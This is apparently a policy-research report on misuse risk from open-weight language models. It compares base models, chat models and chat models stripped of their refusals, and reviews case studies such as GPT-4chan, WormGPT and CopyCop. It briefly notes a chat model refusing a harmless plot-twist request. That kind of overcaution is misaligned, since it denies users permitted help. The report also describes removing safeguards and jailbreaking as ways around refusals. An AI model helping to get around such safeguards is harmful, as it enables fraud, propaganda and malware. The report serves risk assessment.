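# Pretrained base models as a baseline for the misuse risk of open-weight AI

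## Base models, chat models and the comparison between them

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, each time estimating which piece is likely to come next. Developers often publish a model as both a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and a chat model, which has been trained further to follow instructions and, usually, to decline harmful ones.

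Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model writes. Anyone can then download this open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, notes that this matters for misuse because people can remove the model's safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies. A stripped model is a chat model whose refusals someone has removed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in their November update on safeguards for *International AI Safety Report* that many stripped models were already in circulation.

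Whether a chat model with its refusals removed makes someone more dangerous depends on what else that person could have used. Removing the refusals adds little if the base model, or an older model that never refused anything, would have given nearly the same help. But if the chat model learned skills in its later training that these alternatives lack, removing the refusals makes those skills available for harmful work too. Knowing what each stage of training does helps show which case is more plausible.

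### How developers make a chat model

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The developer collects an enormous body of text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the training program compares this with the token that actually follows, and the weights shift slightly to make that token more probable next time. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes the result as a probability distribution over strings of text, trained to minimise a quantity called cross-entropy loss. For a passage of tokens x₁, x₂, … x_T, the loss is

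loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T−1)]

The loss is large wherever the model assigned a low probability to what came next. The formula doesn't refer to questions, answers or users. Pretraining produces the base model, and for a leading model it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

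All training after pretraining is post-training, and it usually begins with instruction tuning. The developer trains the model further on pairs of instructions and good responses, with markers that show where the user's text ends and the model's begins. The model still predicts the next token, but according to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), it now strongly tends to continue a question with an answer.

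In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) popularized a version in which people ranked several outputs for the same request. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI then trained the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. Two newer methods are now also common. Direct preference optimization learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces human judgments with a check that a program can run, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests.

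Refusal training uses these same tools and is often not a separate stage. The developer adds examples in which the model declines harmful requests, and rewards it for declining. Many developers also invent attacks on their own model and train it to resist them. Bengio and colleagues distinguish this training from removing dangerous material before pretraining, which aims to keep the model from acquiring the knowledge. Refusal training changes what the model does with knowledge it may well have.

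Instruction tuning created the need for refusals, because a model that does what users ask will also help users with bad intentions. OpenAI acknowledged this when it introduced its first instruction-following models, and called reliable refusal "an important open research problem".

Olmo 3 shows the proportions of pretraining and post-training clearly because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and code along with the weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version with 32 billion parameters (individual weights) trained first on about 5.5 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then on another 100 billion to extend the length of text it can handle. These three stages took about 47 days on a cluster that grew to 1,024 chips, and post-training took about nine days.

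Post-training then turns the Olmo 3 base model into a conversational model and, separately, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Both go through instruction tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A smaller experimental line applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Post-training also differs between developers. In the published checkpoints (saved states) of open models that *Represented but misread* (2026) lists, reinforcement learning comes before preference optimization for Apertus 1.5 and after it for OLMo 2. OLMo 2 has two intermediate models between the base model and the finished chat model, and Apertus 1.5 has three, each with only part of the post-training.

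### One harmless question, two kinds of response

Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, illustrated the difference between a base model and one tuned to follow instructions with a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old (Kahn, 2022, *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*). GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might well continue with a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old, and then one to explain the big bang. A model tuned to follow instructions would write a few simple sentences about astronauts.

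GPT-3 continued the prompt with a list of requests because it estimates which text is likely to come next. Text on the internet contains many lists of exercises and essay topics, and the most likely text after one item in such a list is another item. GPT-3 was therefore working as designed, although its continuation doesn't help a parent.

Other base models fail in related ways. *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes base models that repeat the question, invent further questions, add background without answering, or answer in an unwanted form. Some reply "I don't know" or give a simplistic answer. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) explains that the developers of this open multilingual model published tuned versions alongside the base model because people find it hard to judge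 a model's quality by talking to it when it has not learned basic skills such as answering questions.

Newer base models can behave quite differently from GPT-3. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) includes a harmless test in which the smaller Olmo 3 base model is given the question "How can I kill a Python process?" (that is, stop a running program), formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The model names a suitable function and starts on an example, much as a chat model would. A likely reason is that its developers deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the second phase of base training, which Ettinger and colleagues say was done to prepare for post-training. A model described as "only pretrained" may therefore have seen more than ordinary documents, so findings about GPT-3 need to be tested again on each new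 base model.

### The alternatives, and the question as a subtraction

Someone looking for help with a harmful project has roughly five places to turn.

- Web search, with the papers, manuals and forums it leads to. There are no refusals to remove, but the person must find, understand and combine the material alone.
- An older model without refusal training. Its weights have been public for years, and it knows nothing that appeared after its training data was collected.
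- A raw base model, used just as the developer published it.
- A tuned base model, meaning a base model that outsiders have trained to follow instructions while leaving out the refusals.
- A stripped chat model, which may keep most of what the developer's post-training taught it, minus the refusals.

A tuned base model and a stripped chat model seem similar to a user, since both respond to requests and neither is meant to decline. They differ in who did the post-training. Outsiders may have tuned the base model with a few thousand examples and a small budget, while the developer may have spent months on the chat model and used a great deal of computing power. If the tuned base model performs nearly as well as the stripped chat model, the developer's chat model gave a malicious user little that they couldn't already get by tuning the base model.

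Write H for the help that a particular person can get from a source for a particular harmful task. The central question then is the size of

H(stripped chat model) − max[H(web search), H(older model), H(raw base model), H(tuned base model)]

The term after the minus sign is the baseline. It uses the best of the other options because a determined person would choose that one, or a combination if that works better. Researchers call the gain in what a person can achieve uplift, and an uplift figure means little unless they state the baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as the risk a release adds beyond existing models and other technologies. This applies the same subtraction to the risk to society instead of the help one person gets.

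The result depends heavily on how the comparison is set up. H differs between a novice and a trained chemist, and between writing a threatening letter and running a laboratory procedure. It also depends on elicitation, the effort put into getting a model to perform at its best. An experimenter who spends weeks on the stripped model and one afternoon on the base model will find a large difference, partly because of the unequal effort.

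When a developer releases a base model and a chat model on the same day, comparing the stripped chat model with its base model shows what the chat version added. Measuring what the whole release added requires a comparison with models that were already public, because the base model was part of the release. Sometimes there is no raw base model to compare with. Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba released Qwen 3 32B without one.

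This subtraction is easy to confuse with the safety gap, which Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) define in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* as the difference in dangerous capability between a chat model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. They estimate dangerous capability as the share of harmful requests the model complies with, multiplied by its accuracy on test questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge.

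The two answers can be far apart, as some invented figures show. Suppose a released chat model gets 60% of the test questions right and complies with 5% of harmful requests, for a score of 0.03. With its refusals stripped out, it complies with 95% and scores 0.57. The safety gap is 0.54, which is alarming as a measure of how much protection the refusals gave. But if an older public model complies with everything and gets 50% of the questions right, it scores 0.50, and the stripped model adds only 0.07 to what people already had. A developer needs the safety gap to judge whether its safeguards work, and needs both numbers to decide whether to publish the model at all.

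### Where the alternatives can differ

Four properties decide how much help a source gives.

- Knowledge: whether the correct information is there to be had.
- Willingness to comply: whether the model attempts the request or declines it.
- Instruction following and coherence: whether the output addresses what the person asked and holds together from beginning to end.
- Reliability over many steps: whether the model can carry a long task through without an error that ruins it.

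Post-training can affect all three properties, and not always in the same direction. Refusal training lowers willingness, and removing the refusals is meant to restore it. Instruction tuning mainly improves the third property. The effect on knowledge is more disputed, since most of the facts come from pretraining but later training can make them easier to retrieve.

Single-question tests make it easy to overlook reliability. If a model gets each step of a task right 95% of the time, and any wrong step causes the task to fail, it will complete a twenty-step task about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is about 82%. Success rates are higher when the model or the user notices and corrects mistakes, but two models that look nearly equal on short questions can still be far apart on long tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on research published before December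 2025, says that agents, which are models that act through software tools, lost track of their progress as tasks grew longer and could be derailed even by a pop-up advertisement.

These properties also explain why a low refusal rate is weak evidence of danger. The refusal rate is popular because it is easy to measure, since testers only have to send the model a list of harmful requests and count how many it refuses. But a base model that responds to each request by generating more requests has a refusal rate of zero without providing any help. Wang and colleagues make this point about base models in general, so they also rate the relevance, factual accuracy and detail of the output. For tasks that take many steps, *AgentHarm* (2024), a set of tests for agents, includes both capability and compliance in its score. It also pairs each harmful task with a benign one, which can help testers distinguish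 a model that refuses from one that can't do the task.

Measuring harmful help directly would involve asking a model realistic dangerous questions and having experts check its answers against correct ones. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and warn that publishing one could be a security risk. They use the product of compliance and accuracy as a substitute, which has no separate term for whether a model can sustain a long project.

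### Two meanings of "base"

The original papers use the term "base model" in two senses. Strictly, it means the pretrained checkpoint, before any training as an assistant. Many researchers also use "base" for whatever model an experiment started from, which can be a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests.

Some sources also use "base" for models that have been trained further after pretraining. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, compared a "Base" version of Meta's Llama-2-70B, which was the chat-tuned model, with a "Spicy" version tuned to remove its safeguards. On Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open weights, a field called "base_model" records which model a modified model derives from. The example in Hugging Face's *Model Cards* is Zephyr 7B, a chat model. *The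 Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of energy use, includes a round of supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples in the "shared base" of Olmo 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a base model as the product of pretraining, but elsewhere describes releasing a model as making "the base model" accessible.

Comparing a chat model with a version with its refusals removed shows what help the refusals were blocking, but not whether a pretrained checkpoint would have given the same help, even if the column is labelled "base". The exact name of the checkpoint is the safest guide to which kind of model was tested. Meta published the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 both with and without "Chat" in the name, and only the one without it is a base model in the strict sense.

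## GPT-2 to LLaMA: the older models without refusal training

GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-J and the original LLaMA came out between 2019 and 2023 as base models, with no training to refuse requests. Anyone can still download GPT-2, GPT-J and LLaMA, so whatever harmful help they give belongs to the baseline. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights and offered access through its own servers, but researchers tested GPT-3 for misuse more closely than the others, and their results show what a base model of that generation could do.

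### GPT-2 and the nine-month wait

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. It published only the smallest at first because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It published the middle two sizes in May and August, and the largest in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes what OpenAI and its partners learned in the meantime.

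OpenAI monitored forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2, probably because of the press coverage, but no sign that anyone was doing it. Those who talked about it seemed to understand little about machine learning. GPT-2's unreliability also limited the harm. The model had no refusal training, but it was still hard to get consistently convincing messages from it without a person checking them. OpenAI monitored only public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this could miss sophisticated criminal groups and governments, several of which had experimented with language models.

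Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, working with Cornell University, tested whether readers found GPT-2's continuations of a real New York Times story credible. They generated 20 versions with each of three model sizes and showed readers the three or four most readable from each. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's versions credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger models, the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to that for the real article.

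A follow-up study without hand-picked texts scored clarity, accuracy and believability separately. Accuracy varied more between model sizes than clarity or believability did, but readers cared more about believability, and many who noticed mistakes explained them away. A fake news story can still convince readers despite the kind of error that would make a laboratory procedure fail.

By the end of the nine months, holding back the largest model gave little protection. OpenAI had already described it and published the smaller versions, and student researchers had published a similar model. Solaiman and colleagues made an early form of the marginal-risk argument when they reasoned that motivated people could reproduce the results whether or not OpenAI released the model.

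### GPT-3 as a writer of propaganda

One of OpenAI's partners, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, had trained GPT-2 to write extremist manifestos. That took a large collection of real manifestos and 10 to 12 hours of extra training, and everything the tuned model wrote still sounded like a manifesto. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, reported that GPT-3 needed only a few short examples. It could imitate forum discussions as well as manifestos, write in Russian (with more grammatical errors than in English), and answer questions about extremist groups, mostly correctly. McGuffie and Newhouse took their examples from the first or second attempt to avoid showing only the best results.

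GPT-3 contained more knowledge than GPT-2 and was easier to adapt. McGuffie and Newhouse thought extremists were likely to succeed in using such a model if it had no safeguards. But they didn't test its output on readers, and recommended a survey to measure how believable and effective the text was. Their study shows that two specialists found the output convincing, but it doesn't show that the output would recruit anyone.

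*Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), by Ben Buchanan and colleagues at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. GPT-3 excelled at writing many short messages on one theme with little human involvement. It did well at medium-length stories, more consistently after extra training, and reasonably well at rewriting news articles with a new slant. It also copied the style of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, although the researchers couldn't say how potential followers would respond.

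A person worked with GPT-3 on the other two tasks, targeting particular groups and changing people's views. Survey respondents were twice as likely to oppose sanctions on China after reading five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected. According to IFLScience, the sample was 1,171 Americans. GPT-3's main weaknesses were unfocused narratives and a tendency towards extreme views.

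The doubling doesn't show how a human propagandist's messages would have done. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared human propaganda with GPT-3's in a December 2021 survey of 8,221 US adults. The researchers took six articles from real covert campaigns, which probably served Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic. They then asked respondents whether they agreed with each original article's main claim.

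| What respondents had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from prompts in better English | 46.4% |
| The same, counting only the best of three per topic | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points compared with no article, but agreement was 3.9 points lower than with these campaigns' existing propaganda. A state with its own writers would have gained cheaper and faster writing, but not more persuasive writing. The last row is biased in GPT-3's favor, because Goldstein and colleagues chose its best articles by how respondents had reacted to them and didn't select among the originals in the same way.

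### GPT-J, LLaMA and public weights

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) notes that using language models skilfully for propaganda still took operational know-how and infrastructure. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a large YouTube channel, had both. In 2022, Kilcher further trained GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, on posts from a 4chan board where many users express racist and antisemitic views. Kilcher called the result GPT-4chan and used bots to post its output on the same board.

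According to The Gradient (2022), the bots wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days. The posts confused users at first, but users soon recognized the bots by how often they posted. Kilcher said the bots made "somewhat incoherent statements about themselves".

Kilcher also published the model. People downloaded it more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face disabled access, and several posted copies elsewhere. Fortune (2022) reported that Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". Kilcher asked critics to name one actual or even likely harm that GPT-2 or GPT-J couldn't already cause.

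The Gradient replied that GPT-4chan was already tuned to produce hate speech and came with code for running it on a server, which saved work for someone who could program but didn't know AI. GPT-4chan gave a skilled person little that GPT-J didn't, but it made producing hate speech easier for everyone else. Kilcher didn't publish the bots' code, and noted that most websites require a login. Getting posts onto a website was a bigger obstacle than any weakness in the model's writing.

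LLaMA was a more capable base model, and Meta meant to give it only to approved researchers. *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* (Computing) reported that a download of the model appeared on 4chan on 3 March 2023, about a week after Meta began taking requests for access. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta about the risk of spam, fraud, malware and harassment. According to their letter, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son who needs money, but LLaMA wrote it.

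That comparison measures only willingness. Most people could write such a note themselves, so LLaMA would mainly help a swindler who needs thousands of them or writes poor English. After three months, the senators could point only to modest misuse, in which people had used LLaMA to generate profiles and automate conversations on Tinder. They also mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers built from LLaMA and soon took offline, partly because it gave incorrect information. LLaMA had little training in following instructions, and Alpaca showed that outsiders could quickly add some, although factual accuracy was harder to add.

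### Fluent text and expert help

Spam, hate posts, propaganda and most phishing emails need only fluent text. Readers forgive mistakes, the sender can discard a bad draft in seconds, and a campaign can succeed even if most people ignore it. The older base models were already adequate for much of this work. A chat model with its refusal training removed can make it faster and more convenient. But GPT-3's articles came within four points of real propaganda in persuasiveness without anyone selecting the best ones, so any gain in persuasiveness over the older models may be small.

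Writing working malicious software or carrying out a dangerous laboratory procedure takes expertise. A novice can't tell which draft is wrong, and one error may spoil everything after it. None of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 studies described here tested whether the models could help with such work. The argument that they were poor at it rests mainly on their mistakes in easier tasks, such as GPT-2's inaccurate details and GPT-3's wandering narratives. Goldstein and colleagues considered articles of roughly 150 to 300 words a hard test, because language models usually got worse as texts grew longer. A model with that problem would have given poor guidance over weeks of technical work.

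Current open-weight models have far surpassed these results. The strongest can write a program, run it and correct their own errors over many steps. GPT-2 and GPT-J are therefore too low a baseline for measuring expert help, because almost any modern model would seem to add a great deal by comparison.

### Which models criminals and propagandists chose

WormGPT, a well-known criminal chatbot that appeared on a hacking forum in July 2023, may have run on an older base model. Its developer told Krebs on Security (2023) that it had used GPT-J since its launch and had about 200 paying customers. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also describes it as "reportedly" built on GPT-J and notes the developer's claim to have trained it on malware data. If these claims are true, WormGPT was a base model tuned on malware data.

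The evidence for this is mostly the seller's own claims. The security firm SlashNext did generate a phishing email with WormGPT and found it persuasive. But Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, paid for access and never received it, and other buyers had the same complaint. They still estimated WormGPT's revenue at more than $28,000 in two months. WormGPT's own developer told Krebs on Security that it was no different from any other uncensored AI, or from ChatGPT with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around refusals.

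Lin and colleagues searched 13,353 listings on nine underground marketplaces and forums and identified 14 malicious AI services. They obtained samples of nine and traced four directly to OpenAI models. Clues suggested that two others used OpenAI models and one used an uncensored version of Llama 2. Among the 212 services and free projects they studied, OpenAI's models were the most frequent target.

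Most of these sellers used a company's hosted models even though they could have downloaded GPT-J for free. One likely reason is that the hosted models followed instructions better, since OpenAI had by then trained them to do so. Another is that sellers who passed requests on to OpenAI didn't need hardware to run a model.

Threat reports aren't enough to determine which reason mattered more. They cover sellers who advertise and operators who make mistakes, but a careful group running a base model on its own computers may leave no trace. The reports also can't show what the same people would have achieved with another tool.

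Criminal tools found later seem to rely on newer chat models. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes two tools that the security company Cato Networks traced in 2025. One was a thin layer on top of Grok, xAI's chat model, and the other used a model from the French company Mistral. CyberScoop identifies the Mistral model as Mixtral, which has open weights, and reports that sellers usually assemble such tools from open-source models.

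*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and was part of a Russian-linked propaganda operation. Until September 2023, its operators mostly copied articles from other sites. Then they began rewriting them with AI, and daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. In a survey, the rewritten articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones. The study can't rule out that something else changed at the same time.

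A note left in one DC Weekly article named OpenAI's GPT-3 as the article's author. Other notes described how the text matched the political slant the operators had asked for. These notes read more like the output of a model trained to follow instructions than that of the GPT-3 that Buchanan and colleagues tested.

Recorded Future (2024), a threat intelligence company, linked the site's reported owner, John Mark Dougan, to a wider network it calls CopyCop. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the company judged that the network was likely running an uncensored version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on its own servers. Dougan had spoken publicly of using an uncensored Llama, and a television interview showed software for running models locally. The exact version is less certain because the analysts inferred it partly from which uncensored versions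 were most popular online.

In some CopyCop articles, the model asked for clarification instead of writing the news story. Recorded Future suspects that removing the refusals had weakened the model's ability to follow instructions, although a model this small might make such mistakes anyway. An "uncensored" model could also be either a chat model with its refusals removed or a tuned base model, and Recorded Future's evidence doesn't establish which kind CopyCop used.

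## InstructGPT, LIMA and GPT-4: what training as an assistant adds

Before the underground sellers chose OpenAI's hosted models, the company had measured how strongly people prefer InstructGPT, its first family of models that follow instructions.

### A small tuned model against a large raw one

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 further. About 40 contractors wrote example responses and ranked the model's outputs. The datasets were small, with about 13,000 prompts for instruction tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

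Contractors then judged each model's responses against those of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with instruction tuning only. The prompts came from customers whose data OpenAI hadn't used in training. By this measure, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the original GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. In a direct comparison of the 175-billion-parameter versions, contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time.

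Adding a few examples of instructions and responses to the prompt closed some of that gap, with GPT-3 losing 71% of the time instead of 85%. Two researchers had each spent an hour looking for a good prompt, far less effort than went into InstructGPT, so a longer search might have narrowed the gap further. Customers had written the test prompts for earlier versions of InstructGPT, which could have favored it, but the results hardly changed on prompts written for GPT-3.

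Contractors, not the users themselves, chose which response seemed closer to what the user wanted, and they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. OpenAI generally told them to skip prompts that required expertise they didn't have. Their preferences are therefore good evidence about everyday writing and questions, but poor evidence about whether a technical procedure would work.

The training that made people prefer InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's didn't always improve accuracy. In tasks such as summarizing, where everything should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But reinforcement learning at first lowered scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing pretraining text back into the training.

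InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions too, because OpenAI had put helpfulness first during training. A malicious user would therefore have found few refusals to remove. When researchers explicitly asked InstructGPT for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

### Exam scores before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports a more direct test of what a model knows. OpenAI gave the GPT-4 base model and the finished chat model the multiple-choice questions from 28 exams, ranging from law school admission to wine certificates. The base model averaged 73.7% and the chat model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on these exams came mainly from pretraining.

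Each prompt gave the base model solved questions from a similar exam, which showed what an answer should look like, and the exam supplied the options. The result shows that the base model had the relevant knowledge and could use it when given the format. OpenAI didn't compare the two models on free-response questions, because its method of collecting written answers probably favored the chat model. Someone who wants help with a harmful project needs written answers, so the exam comparison leaves out much of what matters for misuse.

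The nearly equal averages also hide large differences between exams:

| Exam (multiple-choice questions) | GPT-4 base model | GPT-4 chat model |
|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| US chemistry olympiad, local section | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| All 28 exams, average | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Most of these exams have only a few dozen multiple-choice questions, so chance could explain differences of this size. The two gains in chemistry would matter for misuse if they were real, but the data aren't enough to tell whether they are. By contrast, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that the base model scored 3–5% higher than the released one in medicine.

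Post-training did help on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than the older GPT-3.5, while the chat model was much better, probably because a model trained to continue internet text also learns the mistakes common in it.

Post-training made GPT-4's confidence less reliable. The base model was well calibrated, meaning that when it gave an answer a 70% probability, it was right about 70% of the time. The chat model's probabilities matched its accuracy much less well. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback generally cause this problem, even when accuracy improves. Good calibration could in principle help a novice tell which answers to trust, but it is a property of the model's token probabilities,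 which a novice who reads only the text won't see.

### A thousand examples

If a base model already has the knowledge, a little training might be enough to make it usable. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, tested this with the largest of Meta's original LLaMA models, at 65 billion parameters. They trained it on 1,000 prompts with responses, without reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the others themselves.

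"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use when interacting with people. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough for the later training.

Zhou and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare LIMA's responses with those of five other models on 300 prompts. LIMA did at least as well as DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, in 65% of cases, and at least as well as GPT-4 in 43%. These figures count ties in LIMA's favor, so the workers preferred GPT-4 more than half the time. LIMA also beat a version of the same LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca project. The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves and rated half of them excellent. Only six failed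 to do what the prompt asked.

LIMA had more trouble with conversation, failing to follow the prompt within three exchanges in six of ten tests. Adding 30 example dialogues to the training data reduced failures from 15 in 42 responses to one in 46. But in a test with a smaller LLaMA model, training on 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples didn't improve the results, though more varied prompts and better answers did.

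LIMA isn't quite a tuned base model in the sense used here, because 13 of its 1,000 training examples partly or fully refused a request. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than commercial models and that an unlucky sample could produce a weak response.

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* shows that a base model needs even less than LIMA's examples provide to learn to follow instructions. The researchers tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on a slightly larger version of the LIMA dataset, then had a language model compare its responses with those of other versions of the model. A score of 50% would mean equal quality.

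| Version of Llama 2 7B | Wins against the LIMA-tuned version |
|---|---|
| Raw base model | 2.4% |
| Tuned on LIMA's answers, without the questions | 43.3% |
| Tuned only on mathematics problems | 23.7% |
| Tuned only on poems | 22.9% |
| Tuned only on chess games | 2.1% |

The model tuned on poems could write a biography or a recipe when asked. The base model had evidently learned which answers belong to which questions, though it rarely produced them. About 80% of the time, it gave the right answer a higher probability than an answer to a different question, slightly more often than the tuned model did.

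Meta may have already included instruction data in pretraining, which could have affected the results, so the researchers repeated the tests with an early OLMo model. Its developers hadn't deliberately included such data, and the results were similar. Outsiders can train a base model to respond to requests without using harmful examples, and even training on data meant for an unrelated purpose can partly achieve this.

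### Prompting instead of tuning

A user may not need to change the weights. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined how much a chat model differs from its base model. They took responses written by a Llama 2 chat model. At each token, they gave the base model the question and the response so far, and checked how it ranked the token the chat model had chosen.

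The chat model's token was also the base model's most likely token in 77.7% of positions, and was among its three most likely in 92.2%. Most of the remaining differences involved stylistic words, such as "However" and "Thank", or refusals and warnings. The differences were most common near the start of a response.

This method overstates how similar the two models are in use, because the base model was always given the preceding part of a good response, which it might not have produced on its own. A 200-token response would also contain about 16 tokens that the base model ranked below third place, and in a calculation one of those could determine whether the result is right.

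Lin and colleagues then put three example responses and some general guidance in the base model's prompt. GPT-4 rated the models' answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model scored 3.70 without the examples and 4.72 with them, while Meta's chat model scored 4.50. Some of the base model's advantage may come from the chat model's excessive caution. The chat model refused, for example, to suggest a plot twist for a murder mystery. Removing its refusals could close that part of the gap. The prompted base models remained weak at mathematics and programming.

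*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko et al., 2024) repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, a widely used test in which the model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. Zhao and colleagues also had access to the GPT-4 base model, which OpenAI never released publicly.

| Model | First answer: prompted base / chat | Follow-up: prompted base / chat |
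|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 |

Llama 2, which Lin and colleagues used, was a favorable case for prompting a base model. Llama 3's chat version was much better than Llama 2's, but prompting got little more out of the newer base model than the older one. Prompted base models had particular difficulty with follow-up questions, partly because the examples in the prompt showed only single exchanges. Using examples with two exchanges raised the follow-up score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model from 5.31 to 6.44.

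Zhao and colleagues also tuned two smaller base models on up to 4,000 examples. This nearly closed the gap with the developers' own chat models, and the tuned models handled follow-up questions well although their training data contained none. Adding more examples to the prompt stopped helping after about 30. Prompting is therefore a reasonable way to test a base model on single questions, but it underestimates what the model can do after some tuning.

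Sampling settings affect how well a base model answers even without examples in the prompt. After researchers changed how one Mistral base model chose among likely tokens, it scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples, compared with 7.00 with three. Poor settings can make a base model seem far less capable in an evaluation than it is.

### Where the hypothesis fails

In most of these studies, people or language models judged the responses, and both can mistake good style for good answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, one on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems with worked solutions.

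On new mathematics problems, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the mathematics version 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their responses to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24%. The LIMA version wrote like a helpful assistant, and GPT-4o favored that style even though most of the answers were wrong. On questions that required combining several facts, however, the version trained on such questions was both more accurate and more often preferred.

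Raghavendra and colleagues also tracked what improved as they added examples. The model mostly stopped making formatting mistakes after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning mistakes continued to fall up to the full set of 7,500 mathematics problems. Across several models and tasks, accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted for each model and task. Each further gain takes more data than the last, but accuracy didn't level off after the first thousand examples.

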